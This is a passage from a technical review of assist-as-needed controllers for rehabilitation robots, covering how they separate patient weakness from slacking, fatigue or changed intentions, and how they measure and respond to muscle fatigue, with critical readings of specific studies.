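
Eleven people tested the controller, all at least six months after a stroke. They first followed a cursor to seven targets spread across the workspace, and all of them reached every target with the robot's help. They then moved the hand back and forth between two targets at chest height, 20 times with forgetting and 20 times without.

Without forgetting, the robot's upward force climbed until it carried nearly 100% of the arm's weight, regardless of how impaired the patient was. Even patients who could do much of the lifting themselves left almost all of it to the robot. With forgetting at 0.1 per second, the robot gave significantly less help, and the amount varied roughly with the patient's Fugl-Meyer score, so less impaired patients did more of their own lifting. Tracking errors grew but stayed under 2 centimetres, which matters little in this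 task.

Another version of the test resembles the rest break in the running example. Patients relaxed completely for the first five movements, while the robot learned to carry the passive arm, and then they began to move actively. The robot's force stayed high unless the controller included forgetting, which lowered the force until patients carried as much of the load as they could.

Wolbrecht and colleagues had reported the same pattern a year earlier in nine people with stroke and three unimpaired people, who carried a weight of 8.9 newtons to make the task more tiring. The controller without forgetting took over most of the lifting from every participant, including the unimpaired ones, which is evidence against weakness as the only explanation. But the two reports are probably not independent, because the three patients shown in detail have the same Fugl-Meyer scores in both reports.

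These experiments show that forgetting raises patients' contribution within a session, but not that it improves recovery. The only training result comes from one woman who practised for eight weeks, with no comparison participant.

To choose the forgetting rate, the researchers asked pilot participants to stay passive and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm into the target, then used the highest rate at which it still could. A patient who did nothing would therefore still reach every target, so the controller does not make her work. When she doesn't work, it leaves a slightly larger error and relies on her motor system to respond to it.

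### Estimating the patient's force

Pneu-WREX infers weakness from errors and assumes that weakness depends on the hand's position. The controller in *Minimal Assist-as-Needed Controller for Upper Limb Robotic Rehabilitation* (Pehlivan, Losey and O'Malley, 2016) assumes nothing about the nature of the patient's abilities. It estimates her force as she moves, without a force sensor.

As with Balasubramanian's ratio, the estimate comes from the motor forces and a model of the machine. If holding the arm steady takes 10 newtons and the motors supply 6, the patient must be supplying the other 4.

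The controller then calculates how much help will keep the position error within a bound. Designers can widen the bound to give the patient more room to make mistakes and correct them. The bound works much like the tolerance band, but the controller now has a running estimate of the patient's contribution. In principle, it can respond to a sudden muscle spasm that a map of weak positions would not predict.

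Evidence from patients is limited. Researchers first validated similar algorithms with healthy people. In one validation with an impaired person, they inferred the person's involvement from muscle activity.

### Controllers that learn from therapists

A skilled therapist adjusts help by feel, so several groups have tried to make robots learn this from therapists. In *A Bicycle Cranking Model for Assist-as-needed Robotic Rehabilitation Therapy* (Maaref, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2016), a therapist demonstrates a task several times, such as opening a self-closing door. A statistical model records the average performance and how much it varies. When the patient does the same task, the robot compares her performance with the therapist's at each stage and helps only if she falls short.

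The bicycle in the title is an analogy for how the robot helps. A patient who outperforms the demonstration gets no push from the robot, just as a rider who coasts downhill faster than she pedals gets no push from the chain.

The help includes an integral term that could encourage slacking, because it adds up past errors so that the remaining error shrinks towards zero. In the running example, a robot with fR = 1 does the same thing, and the patient ends up lifting nothing. Maaref and colleagues mention that the controller can reset the sum, but they present this as a way to prevent excessive build-up rather than slacking.

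In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2025) have a therapist correct the patient's movements through a pair of robot arms. The patient holds one arm, and the other, in front of the therapist, repeats the patient's movements. If the therapist pushes on the second arm with more than 10 newtons, the software places a point on the path to correct that part of the movement. In the next round, the patient's robot follows a path that passes near these few points and otherwise keeps to the average of the patient's recent attempts. A regression model then learns to place the points without the therapist.

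Two able-bodied lab members tested the system, one acting as the therapist and the other as the patient, with an elastic band impeding the patient's arm. The robot used less corrective force than a controller that pulled towards a fixed path, and the movements were smoother than when the therapist's force went directly to the patient. Hou and colleagues treat low corrective force as a sign of active participation, but a robot can reduce its force even if the patient's effort hasn't increased.

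They also call the average of the patient's recent attempts her "motion preferences". But in this experiment an elastic band was pulling her arm off course, so the average reflected the band's pull at least as much as anything she wanted. With a real patient, the same calculation could record weakness or spasticity as a preference and build it into the path.

*Tele-rehabilitation with online skill transfer and adaptation in ℝ³ × S³* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a pair of robot arms. The therapist demonstrates an exercise remotely, and the patient's robot learns to repeat it within a few rounds. The experiment assumes a passive patient and includes no trial with patients. The paper leaves assist-as-needed control to future work, so the robot can repeat the therapist's movement but does not yet decide how much help the patient needs.

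Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and keeps those that earn a high score. Hou and colleagues cite one such assist-as-needed controller, AR3n, by Pareek, Nisar and Kesavadas (2023). This approach can spare designers from writing the rule for giving help, but they still have to write the score. A score that penalises only error would reward a robot for doing all the work, for the same reason as in the running example. A penalty on help prevents this, and its size has the same role as λR on the treadmill.

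### When performance stands in for need

All these controllers need some measure of how much help the patient requires, and most of them infer it from how well she performs. *Admittance Control Scheme for Implementing Model-based Assistance-As-Needed on a Robot* describes this approach as common, but belongs to a line of work that calculates the need from models of the task instead. *Assist-as-needed robotic rehabilitation strategy based on z-spline estimated functional ability* calls estimating patients' ability accurately a significant challenge. It also relies on performance, estimating ability from the quality of the movement and the time the patient takes.

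Two patients who perform identically may need different amounts of help, because low output can reflect low effort as well as low capability. Suppose both attempt the 10-newton reach with a robot whose fR is 0.9. The first can lift with no more than 2 newtons. The second could manage 15, but she responds weakly to errors, with a gain of 0.075 instead of 0.2, so she also settles at 2. In both cases the robot supplies 5.3 newtons and the shortfall is 2.7. Estimating the patient's force gives 2 newtons for both, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

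A stricter robot would suit only the second patient. With fR at 0.5, that patient's force rises to 3.5 newtons, as the designers of assist-as-needed control intend. The first patient is already working at her limit, so she still lifts with 2 newtons and her shortfall grows from 2.7 newtons to 5.7. She would fail every attempt by a wide margin.

Wolbrecht's result has the same ambiguity. The help varied with the Fugl-Meyer score, which is good evidence that the controller responds to impairment across a group of patients. But if one patient lifts less on Thursday than on Tuesday, the controller increases its help whether her arm is weaker or she is distracted.

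## How can a robot tell cannot from will not?

A controller has to determine why the patient's force is low before it can treat a weaker arm differently from a lapse of attention. If the robot stops helping for a moment during a reach that needs 10 newtons of lift, and the patient supplies only 4, the cause could be weakness, fatigue or slacking, or she may be reaching for something else.

### One reading and three unknowns

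A simplified version of the error-and-effort model shows how well all four causes fit. Let F be the lift that her intended movement needs and u the force she supplies. She minimises

(F − u)² + λ·u²

where λ is again the weight she puts on effort. Her best choice is u = F/(1 + λ). She can follow this rule only up to her capability c, so

u = the smaller of c and F/(1 + λ)

The table gives invented values for each cause, with forces in newtons. Every row produces a lift of 4 newtons.

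| Cause | Capability c | Weight on effort λ | Lift her intended movement needs, F | Sensible response in therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 4, even when rested | 0.1 | 10 | Supply the missing force |
| Fatigue | 4, down from 12 | 0.1 | 10 | Let her rest, or help more for a while |
| Slacking | 20 | 1.5 | 10 | Help less |
| A different intended movement | 20 | 0.1 | 4.4 | Change the planned path |

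Fatigue that only makes lifting feel harder would raise λ instead, and the robot would see the same thing as slacking.

The robot has one equation and three unknowns. Watching a hundred more reaches for the same shelf would let it measure the 4 newtons more precisely, but wouldn't help it choose between the rows. Changing the task would help more. In a reach that needs only 5 newtons, the slacking patient would drop to 2 newtons, while the weak one would still lift with 4. Therapy that repeats one movement many times provides little of this variation.

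### When a robot mistakes a limit for a preference

A robot can get an answer from one reading if it assumes values for the other unknowns. Suppose it knows which shelf she is reaching for and treats her strength as unlimited. It solves 4 = 10/(1 + λ) and finds that λ is 1.5, so she seems to weigh effort one and a half times as heavily as error. If she is actually weak, with a λ of 0.1 and a limit of 4 newtons, she would lift with 9.1 newtons if she could, and the robot has overstated her aversion to effort fifteenfold.

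The robot then also mispredicts how she would respond to help. With 5 newtons of steady help, she would keep lifting with 4 newtons and fall only 1 newton short, but the robot predicts that she would drop to 2. Her force would not start to decline until the help passed 5.6 newtons. With this λ, a therapy robot might withhold help that would not reduce her effort, and an assistive arm might infer that she would rather leave the lifting to the machine.

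A robot that infers need from performance in effect assumes the opposite, that λ is zero. It then takes 4 newtons as the patient's limit, although the slacking patient in the table can produce five times that.

### Learning what a person believes or can do

The preference learner's error also occurs outside rehabilitation. In inverse reinforcement learning, software uses a person's actions to infer a reward function, a score for outcomes, that would make those actions sensible. Most such methods assume that the person acts almost optimally, apart from random slips or some known bias. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) drops part of this assumption by allowing that a person may act sensibly on a mistaken idea of how the world responds.

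Their model gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s as

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum covers all available actions a′. Q is the long-run reward the person expects from an action. It depends both on what she wants and on what she believes her actions will do, so the same choices can result from different combinations of the two. Reddy and colleagues separate them by first watching people do tasks with known rewards. They fit the person's beliefs to those actions, then hold the beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks.

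In a simulated navigation task where the researchers knew the true reward, the standard method learned the wrong reward from a user with mistaken beliefs. It recovered the true reward accurately when it used the beliefs the new method had learned.

Twelve people then played a game in which they used thrusters to land a spacecraft. They crashed often, and their play best fit a model in which the player expects a slower game than the real one. For each command, the software used this model to infer where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would take it there. With this assistance, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which may make the game easier whatever the player believes,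 and nobody can check the inferred beliefs directly.

Even when the rewards are known, several sets of beliefs can explain the same play. With data from only one task, every action can be explained by a belief that all actions lead to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks and, in some tests, favoured beliefs close to the real physics. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They link this to Armstrong and Mindermann's work on the impossibility of deducing both preferences and rationality from behaviour alone.

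A weak patient may have accurate beliefs about her arm while the robot's model of it is wrong. The robot then makes the same kind of error, explaining her choices using options she doesn't have. In therapy, the therapist usually sets the target, which removes one unknown. How much she minds the effort is still unknown, and the therapist cannot set that.

More recent work on robot teammates estimates capability instead of beliefs. A person who always leaves the bulky object for a household robot to carry may be following a plan, or may be unable to lift it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes capability as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. The paper's software generates many possible lists and simulates how the team would do the task if the partner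 had the abilities on each one. It keeps the lists whose simulated behaviour resembles what happened and uses them to estimate which abilities the partner has.

With simulated partners in a household tidying task, this method found almost the whole list within five tasks. Inferring the list was harder with people. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds of a cooking game in which the researchers blocked some of their actions. The software often found no list that fitted, because it simulated only one way of playing for each list and people cooked in their own ways. Simulating many ways of playing reduced the average error for the three kinds of restriction from 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match.

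The improvement came from allowing that people with the same abilities may act differently. Tisnikar and colleagues still take the goal and the rewards as given, and they leave estimating capability and preference together to future work. They also treat each ability as fixed and either present or absent, whereas the patient's arm weakens during a session and can lift some loads but not others.

### Calculating need from a model of the muscles

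A robot can also estimate a person's capability from a musculoskeletal model instead of from performance. The model represents the bones, joints and muscles of the arm, and software can use it to calculate the greatest force the hand could produce in a given position and direction. Carmichael and Liu, in *Experimental Evaluation of a Model-based Assistance-As-Needed Paradigm using an Assistive Robot*, used such a model to set the amount of help before the person had attempted the task. Slacking does not lower this estimate, because it does not depend on how hard the patient tries.

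One healthy person held his or her arm still against a virtual load of 49 newtons that pushed in one of six directions. The researchers then pretended that a muscle group was impaired by cutting its strength in the model to 1%. The robot removed a share of the load equal to the proportion of hand strength lost:

help = (normal strength − impaired strength) / normal strength

With the triceps impaired, calculated strength in one direction fell from 99 to 20 newtons, so the robot removed 80% of the load.

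To judge the help, the researchers used EMG to record muscle activity during unassisted trials. They reasoned that the more a task used a muscle, the more help losing that muscle should bring. The correlation between help and muscle activity was 0.94 for the infraspinatus, a muscle that rotates the shoulder, but only 0.14 for the side of the deltoid. Five of the eight muscle groups had correlations above 0.5. These results are modest grounds for trusting the model with a patient, although the model was generic and had not been fitted to the participant.

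The formula also measures how much strength a person has lost, not how much help they need. With the biceps impaired, calculated strength in another direction fell from 355 to 290 newtons. That is still almost six times the load, yet the robot removed 18% of the load. In therapy, this help would be unnecessary.

The larger difficulty is that the model needs data on which muscles are weak, and by how much. In the experiment, the researchers chose these values. A clinic would have to measure them, probably by asking the patient to push as hard as she can, and the result would again depend on how hard she tries. A therapist who has measured a few muscles well could still use the model to predict what the arm can do in positions she has not tested.

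### Estimating intention and capability together

*Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest attempt to separate the causes during assisted movement, using a wearable robot for the elbow and wrist. The robot's controller keeps two running estimates. The first is the path the person intends, modeled as a smooth bend in a standard path. The second is the most torque, or turning force, that the person can effectively produce at the joint in the current task.

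When a person's arm strays from the standard path, the robot may have misjudged either what she wants or what she can do. If she wants to reach higher, the robot should bend its path upward. If she lacks the strength to follow the path, it should help more. A robot that confuses the two may assist someone who has only changed her target, or mistake a sagging arm for a wish to reach lower.

The controller uses different signs to detect inability and a preference for another path. Someone who wants to go elsewhere keeps pushing against the robot in the same direction, so the controller treats a steady corrective push as evidence that the person wants a new path. It ignores very small pushes and gradually gives old ones less weight, so that a single bump doesn't change the path.

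The controller estimates a person's capability by comparing muscle activity with torque. Suppose calibration put her capability at 40 newton-metres and EMG now shows the muscle working at 30% of its maximum. She should be producing 12 newton-metres. If her arm's movement implies that she is producing only 9, the measurements are consistent only if her capability has dropped to 30 newton-metres. These numbers are invented, and the real estimate combines many recent samples and changes gradually.

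Between the two estimates is a gate, γ, which ranges from 0 to 1. With T for the evidence of a new path, C for the evidence of changed capability and E₀ for a small constant, its target value is

γ = (T + 0.5·E₀) / (T + C + E₀)

For T = 0.6, C = 0.2 and E₀ = 0.1, this gives the path correction a weight of 0.72 and the new capability data a weight of 0.28. With hardly any evidence, γ stays at 0.5. The actual gate moves towards its target gradually, so a brief disturbance has little effect. The controller then predicts the torque that the movement will need and starts to help when that torque exceeds half of the estimated capability.

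Nine healthy people tested the robot. In the first experiment, they reached for low, middle and high targets with no weight, a light weight or a heavy weight on the wrist. The controller was not given the target or the weight. Each person did 81 reaches, 27 each with the gated controller, an ungated version that weighted both kinds of evidence equally, and an ordinary error-based controller with a fixed path.

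| Controller | Average tracking error (radians) | The same in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0.017 | 1.0 |
| Ungated | 0.041 | 2.3 |
| Error-based | 0.127 | 7.3 |

Both versions with two estimates tracked significantly better than the error-based controller. The gate's contribution is less certain, because the gated and ungated versions did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

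Tracking error also favours two of the three controllers. It measures the distance between the arm and the controller's own reference path, and those two could move that path towards the arm. The error-based controller had to keep the path for the middle target even when people were reaching for the high one. For the middle target, where its path was appropriate, its error fell to between 0.067 and 0.093 radians, against about 0.013 for the gated controller. The gated controller still had the lower error in this fairer comparison, but a reference path that follows the arm closely is weak evidence that the controller has correctly inferred what the person intends.

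The gate's behaviour is better evidence. With the middle target and no weight, γ averaged 0.489, close to neutral. Adding a weight lowered it to 0.377 (light) or 0.402 (heavy), shifting the updates towards capability. Changing the target, with no weight, raised it to 0.573 (low) or 0.617 (high), shifting the updates towards the path. These shifts are in the right directions but small.

A weight on the wrist, however, makes the muscles work harder for the same movement without weakening the arm. The controller's model leaves the weight out, so the estimated capability falls. Li and colleagues accept this by defining capability as the torque effectively available in the task. Their first experiment therefore shows that the method can respond differently to a new target and an extra load. It didn't test whether the method can detect slacking, because nobody asked participants to try less.

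In principle, a robot could tell the two apart by estimating capability from the ratio of torque to muscle activation. If a person with a capability of 40 newton-metres eases off from 30% activation to 15%, her torque should halve from 12 newton-metres to 6, leaving the estimate unchanged. If her muscle tires and needs more activation for the same torque, the estimate would fall. But a stroke can also limit how strongly someone can activate a muscle. If that limit drops during a session, activation and torque fall together, and the patient looks as if she is easing off.

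The second experiment tested real fatigue. Participants moved a cup to three heights, lifted weights until tired, and then moved the cup again. Estimated capability fell by 8.0 to 10.8 newton-metres, depending on the height, and average assistance rose by 0.25 to 0.30, but neither change was significant (p = 0.331 and p = 0.488). Tracking error rose significantly, so people moved differently after lifting the weights, but there is no firm evidence that the controller identified the reason. The EMG changes that would have confirmed muscle fatigue were not significant either.

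Calibration has the same problem that the method is meant to solve. Before using the robot, each person was asked to contract the muscles as hard as possible three times, and these contractions set the maximum against which later effort was measured. A patient who held back because of pain or caution would appear to work at a higher percentage of her maximum in every later reach than she really did.

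### Free choice and forced use

The difference between cannot and will not is easier to see when a person has two ways to do a task. After a stroke that weakens one arm, a person can often reach for a cup with either hand. If she can reach it with the weaker arm but always uses the other, this is called nonuse. Andrews and Stewart described it in 1979 in an article subtitled "He can but does he?"

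The idea that nonuse is learned came from experiments by Edward Taub and colleagues on monkeys that had lost feeling in one forelimb. The animals stopped using the limb although they could still move it, and began to use it again when the researchers restrained the other one. On Taub's account, early attempts with the damaged limb fail while the good limb succeeds, and the resulting habit of not using the damaged limb outlasts the original inability. Constraint-induced movement therapy applies this to people. The patient wears a mitt or sling on the better arm for much of the day and practises intensively with the weaker one.

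Forcing a patient to use the weaker arm shows what it can do. It is harder to observe what patients do when free to choose, because people may change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. One established measure is the Motor Activity Log, in which patients recall how they used the arm over several days. Another is the Actual Amount of Use Test, in which patients are secretly filmed during 14 everyday tasks, such as pulling out a chair. The examiner then reveals the filming and asks them to repeat the tasks, using the weaker arm as much as possible. The difference in arm use between the two rounds is the nonuse score. The test no longer works on patients who know about it.

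The Bilateral Arm Reaching Test (BART) uses a time limit instead of secrecy. A light comes on at one of 100 points on a flat surface, and the patient reaches for it quickly with either hand. The patient then repeats the test using only the weaker arm. *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals* (Dennler, Cain and colleagues, 2023) extends this to three dimensions with BARTR, in which a robot arm holds out a lighted button at 100 positions up to 40 centimetres above the table. Patients have 3.1 seconds to press it. They know they are being tested, but as Dennler told Dawson (2023) in *New Robotic System Assesses Mobility After Stroke*, they still have to choose a hand immediately.

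The analysis covered 14 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier and ten without impairment. The nonuse score correlated with the Actual Amount of Use Test at 0.693. Its reliability over three sessions was 0.908, where 1 means perfect agreement. Scores from the first and second sessions agreed less well than those from the second and third, so the researchers recommend a short practice session beforehand.

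One participant with a weaker right arm used it often for low targets on that side but seldom for high ones. Knowing how use varies by target location is more useful to a therapist than a single total because it suggests where to practise. A robot could use the same information to decide where the patient needs encouragement and where she needs support.

The score still mixes choice with ability. Slow movement can raise it, and a patient may move slowly because her arm is weak. Dennler and colleagues take the chance that the patient succeeds with the weaker arm when she has to use it, then subtract a measure of free use. That measure combines how often she chooses the arm, how often unimpaired people would choose it and how quickly she moves compared with them. Without the speed term, the score could never exceed 1, because it would be one number between 0 and 1 minus another. Actual scores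 ran from 0.849 to 1.71, so slow movement must have raised some of them.

Patients who chose the better arm may also have been following the instructions, which asked them to use whichever hand could reach the button fastest and most accurately. A woman whose weaker arm takes twice as long isn't showing a bad habit when she uses the other arm for this task. The same choice at home, when she isn't in a hurry, would be stronger evidence of a bad habit.

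Nonuse also differs from slacking. BARTR measures whether a patient chooses to use an arm, whereas slacking concerns how hard the arm works while a robot is helping it. A therapy robot that controls its assistance can still compare free and forced conditions, because it can create both itself.

### Testing by taking help away

Suppose the therapy robot assigns equal probabilities to its patient being weak and to her slacking. It reduces its help for one reach and measures her force, a method engineers call active probing. A slacking patient will probably lift harder once her hand starts to sag, whereas a weak one has little force to add. In this invented example, the probability that her force rises is 0.7 if she is slacking and 0.05 if she is weak.

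If her force rises, Bayes' rule gives the probability of slacking:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 93%

If it does not rise, the probability of weakness is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 76%

A rise is more informative than no rise, because a weak patient rarely produces one, while a slacking patient fails to respond 30% of the time. A second probe without a rise would bring the probability of weakness to 91% if the two results were independent. They might not be, because a patient who is chatting to the therapist throughout will miss both probes.

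A controller with forgetting already runs a mild form of this probe whenever its help fades. But it responds to the resulting error in the same way whether or not the patient lifted harder as the help faded, so it doesn't use the evidence the probe produces. To learn from the probe, the robot would have to estimate the patient's force separately and record how it changed.

The 93% also assumes that there are only two possible causes. Suppose she may instead be aiming for a lower shelf, and that all three causes are equally likely at first. When the help disappears, her hand may drop below even the lower shelf, so she would lift harder in that case too. If the probability of that is also 0.7, and she does lift harder, then slacking and a lower target are each 48% likely, and weakness is 3% likely. The probe makes weakness very unlikely but doesn't show whether she is slacking or aiming lower.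 A steady push against the robot's path, which Li and colleagues use as evidence of intention, might distinguish the two, and so might asking her where she meant to go.

Probing doesn't distinguish lasting weakness from fatigue either, because in both cases she has no force to add. The robot has to compare her force at different times, such as before and after a rest, to tell them apart.

Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on what the robot would do with the answer. Suppose that helping a slacking patient costs one unit of lost practice and that refusing help to a weak one costs three, because she fails and may give up. At even odds the robot should keep helping, with an expected cost of 0.5. If it probes first, and withdraws help only after a rise, the expected cost falls to 0.225:

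0.5 × 0.05 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.225

The probe is worth doing if its burden is less than the difference of 0.275 units. When the robot's estimated probability that she is weak is already close to 1, the result would not change its decision, so the extra reach would serve no purpose.

Probing is hardest on weak patients, because they are the ones who fail when the robot withdraws its help. A sudden loss of support can let the arm drop or, with a robot that assists walking, make the patient stumble. Probing also takes time and energy that could go into practice. Each half of BARTR takes about 20 minutes, and together they involve up to 200 reaches, which could tire someone with a weak arm and so change the capability the robot is trying to measure.

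Some probes don't require reducing support. The robot can make the target easier, as in the 5-newton reach, or the therapist can ask for more effort while the help stays the same, as Israel and colleagues did in their walking study. Asking is safer than letting the arm sag, but a patient who doesn't respond may not have heard the request, or may think she is already doing her best.

Repeated probes can also change the behaviour they are meant to reveal. If the robot reduces its help on every tenth reach, the patient may learn to save her effort for that reach. The robot can make the timing unpredictable, but then a patient with a weak arm cannot brace for the drop in help.

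## What should the robot do when the person tires?

Suppose the therapy robot has compared the patient's force before and after a rest and inferred that she is tired. Its next step should depend on whether her arm has lost force or she feels exhausted, because one can happen without the other.

### Loss of force and the feeling of exhaustion

Researchers measure loss of force by asking a person for one long maximal contraction, or many repeated ones, and recording how far the force falls. *Difference in Motor Fatigue* lists such tests for stroke and multiple sclerosis. *Four-compartment muscle fatigue model to predict metabolic inhibition and long-lasting nonmetabolic components* explains that force can fall because of peripheral fatigue, which arises in the muscle or where the nerve meets it, or central fatigue, which is a weaker signal from the brain and spinal cord.

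A question about exhaustion can concern this moment (state fatigue) or the past few weeks (trait fatigue), and the answers may differ.

At least three quarters of people with multiple sclerosis have constant or occasional fatigue, according to *Neurostructural and Neurophysiological Correlates of Multiple Sclerosis Physical Fatigue*. *Association Between Fatigue and Motor Exertion in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* points out that this fatigue can follow light activity or appear without any effort. Patients' force can also decline quickly even if their initial strength is normal, but *The Role of Remote Monitoring in Evaluating Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis* notes that this decline may not correlate with the fatigue they report. One possible reason is that a questionnaire measures average fatigue over days or weeks, while a strength test measures the present. A questionnaire score in a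 patient's file may therefore be a poor guide to today's session.

Lasting fatigue affects up to 70% of stroke survivors, according to *Effect of transcranial direct current stimulation on post-stroke fatigue*. De Doncker, Charles and colleagues studied 58 survivors with mild impairment and without depression in *Exploring the relationship between effort perception and poststroke fatigue* (2020). Trait fatigue did not correlate significantly with grip strength, dexterity or arm function, although the participants' impairment varied little. Participants squeezed a handle at 20%, 40% or 60% of their maximum force, aiming to hold it for three seconds. More fatigued participants tended to hold it longer (correlation 0.42).

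De Doncker and colleagues suspect that the brain fails to damp the sensations of muscle contraction, so an ordinary squeeze feels harder. They tested this indirectly by asking participants to judge the length of a line after each squeeze, because effort can influence visual judgements. People with more trait fatigue judged more lines to be long, but these judgements accounted for only 11.6% of the variation in trait fatigue and showed no relationship with state fatigue. The study is better evidence that exhausted people can still produce force than that altered effort perception causes their exhaustion.

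Assistance can also affect perceived fatigue and muscle activity differently. In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026), people lifted loads with and without an exosuit (a wearable robot) and rated their fatigue from 0 to 100 after each trial. The exosuit lowered the ratings throughout, although they rose faster with it. The change in rating from one trial to the next depended on the load, but biceps activity did not predict it. Biceps activity alone would have given a robot a poor estimate of how tired people felt.

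### Signs of fatigue during exercise

A robot cannot keep stopping therapy for maximal contractions, so it needs indirect signs of fatigue. As a muscle tires, the amplitude of its EMG signal tends to rise, because the muscle needs more activation to produce the same force. The signal's median frequency, which splits its power in half, tends to fall.

EMG amplitude is an ambiguous sign of fatigue because it also rises when a person works harder. *Development of Activity-Related Muscle Fatigue during Robot-Mediated Upper Limb Rehabilitation Training* (Octavia, Feys and Coninx, 2015) reports a study in which six people with multiple sclerosis and six healthy people used a robot to lift virtual penguins in five three-minute bouts. The penguins weighed 150 grams for patients and 450 grams for healthy people. From the first bout to the last, EMG amplitude in a shoulder muscle rose by 20% in patients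 and 15% in healthy people. But the healthy group's scores also rose, so some of their extra muscle activity may have come from moving more penguins. Most patients' scores fell at some point, though the overall fall was not significant.

The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. Patients rated how tired their arm was at 4.4 out of 10 on average after three minutes, and at 7.4 after fifteen. Healthy people's ratings rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

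Heart rate is another possible sign of fatigue during walking exercise. In *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction for Gait Therapy* (2025), heart rate and ratings of exertion tended to rise over a session in which people practiced walking after a stroke. Fatigue may explain the rise, but such measures also respond to the novelty of an exoskeleton, the attention it requires and the presence of observers.

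*Evaluation of the construct validity of the Michigan Fatigability Index (MIFI)* argues for relating fatigue to how active the person has been. The robot should respond differently to a fatigue rating of 7 after three gentle reaches than to a 7 after 40 minutes of lifting.

### A model of tiring muscle

Instead of looking for signs of fatigue, software can predict it from the work a muscle has done. Xia and Frey-Law's model, which *Mathematical Models of Localized Muscle Fatigue* describes, divides a muscle's motor units (nerve cells and the fibres they control) into resting, active and fatigued groups. With MR, MA and MF for the sizes of these groups, the equations are:

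dMA/dt = C − φ·MA

dMR/dt = ρ·MF − C

dMF/dt = φ·MA − ρ·MF

Active units tire at rate φ, and fatigued units recover at rate ρ. The drive C moves units between rest and activity to match the task. Her capability at any moment is MA + MR, the force of all units that are not fatigued.

In an invented example, the patient can produce 20 newtons when fresh and has to hold up 8. Let φ be 0.4 per minute and ρ 0.1 per minute. As long as she can hold the load, the fatigued part of her force after t minutes is

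MF = 32 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))

After three minutes she has lost 8.3 newtons of capability, which leaves 11.7. Her hand has not sagged, so a robot that measures only position cannot detect the loss. The table shows what would happen over the next three minutes if the robot changed nothing, carried half of the load or let her rest. Practice is her force multiplied by time.

| Response | Her force (newtons) | Capability at the end (newtons) | Practice (newton-minutes) |
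|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8, then falling to 6.1 | 6.1 | 22.6 |
| Robot carries half | 4 | 9.7 | 12 |
| Rest | 0 | 13.9 | 0 |

Leaving the load unchanged gives her the most practice, but after another 1.7 minutes she can no longer hold it up. Halving the load slows the loss of capability but doesn't reverse it. In this model she can hold a load indefinitely only if it is at most ρ/(φ + ρ) of her fresh strength, which here is 20%, or 4 newtons. Real muscles can also hold small loads for a very long time, and *Exhaustion of Skeletal Muscle Fibers Within Seconds* puts the limit between 2% and 20% of maximum.

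The two rates have to be fitted to each person and muscle, and they do not measure how tired she feels. The model covers peripheral fatigue but not central fatigue, which *Applying a muscle fatigue model when optimizing load-sharing between muscles* describes as hard to model because its effects can last for days. *A four-compartment controller model of muscle fatigue for static and dynamic tasks* adds central fatigue as a second fatigued group with its own rates, so a clinic has to estimate more numbers for each patient.

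### Two robots that respond to fatigue

*Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (Peternel, Tsagarakis, Caldwell and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm designed to share physical work. In one experiment, a person and the robot sawed wood together. At first the robot followed the person's pull and learned the motion. When estimated fatigue in either of two shoulder muscles reached 30%, the robot took over the pulling and the person only had to steady the saw.

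The fatigue index rises towards 1 when muscle activity is above 10% of maximum and falls when activity is lower. The researchers first tried median frequency, but it was inconsistent in sawing, where muscle activity changes rapidly. To calibrate the index, each person held a steady effort until fatigue made it uncomfortable, so even this muscle-based model depends partly on how the person felt.

In four men, average muscle activity fell from 19.2% of maximum to 6.0% after the robot took over. In a polishing task, where the robot took over the pressing while the person chose where to polish, muscle activity fell from 17.2% to 4.6%. The 30% threshold is cautious, because by the model's equations a person working at a steady effort reaches it after about 7% of the time they could keep going.

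The index adds up past effort, so it would not detect that a patient arrived tired or was tiring unusually fast. But slacking does not register as fatigue, because lower muscle activity makes the index rise more slowly or fall.

In *Adaptive robot mediated upper limb training using electromyogram-based muscle fatigue indicators*, Thacham Poyil, Steuber and Amirabdollahian (2020) compared three ways of managing fatigue during an arm exercise. Thirty healthy people, ten in each of three groups, rowed a virtual boat against a robot's resistance. The resistance started at 20% of the highest level each person could manage and normally rose by 10 percentage points every minute. In the first group, it halved when EMG indicated fatigue. In the second, it halved when the person reported fatigue. The third group had no reductions but took a 30-second break after each minute of rowing.

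The software recorded the median frequency early in the session and set a lower limit two standard deviations below the average of those readings. It counted three readings in a row below the limit, about 18 seconds of rowing, as fatigue. One person's average was 76 hertz and the limit 71.6, so a fall of 6% was enough. The method assumes that people start fresh. If a patient arrives tired, her starting frequency may already be low, and the software may then miss any further fatigue.

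| What changed the exercise | Median resistance (newton-seconds per metre) |
|---|---|
| EMG signs of fatigue | 62.5 |
| The person's own report | 144.8 |
| Fixed breaks | 230 |

The EMG group did significantly more repetitions and rowed for longer, but against the least resistance. The stopping rules also favoured them. A session ended when resistance reached 100%, and the group with fixed breaks would reach that level after about nine minutes of rowing, however fresh they were. Only two people in that group reported fatigue. Thacham Poyil and colleagues argue that the groups did comparable work, but their formula multiplies changes in force by changes in position, which does not give mechanical work.

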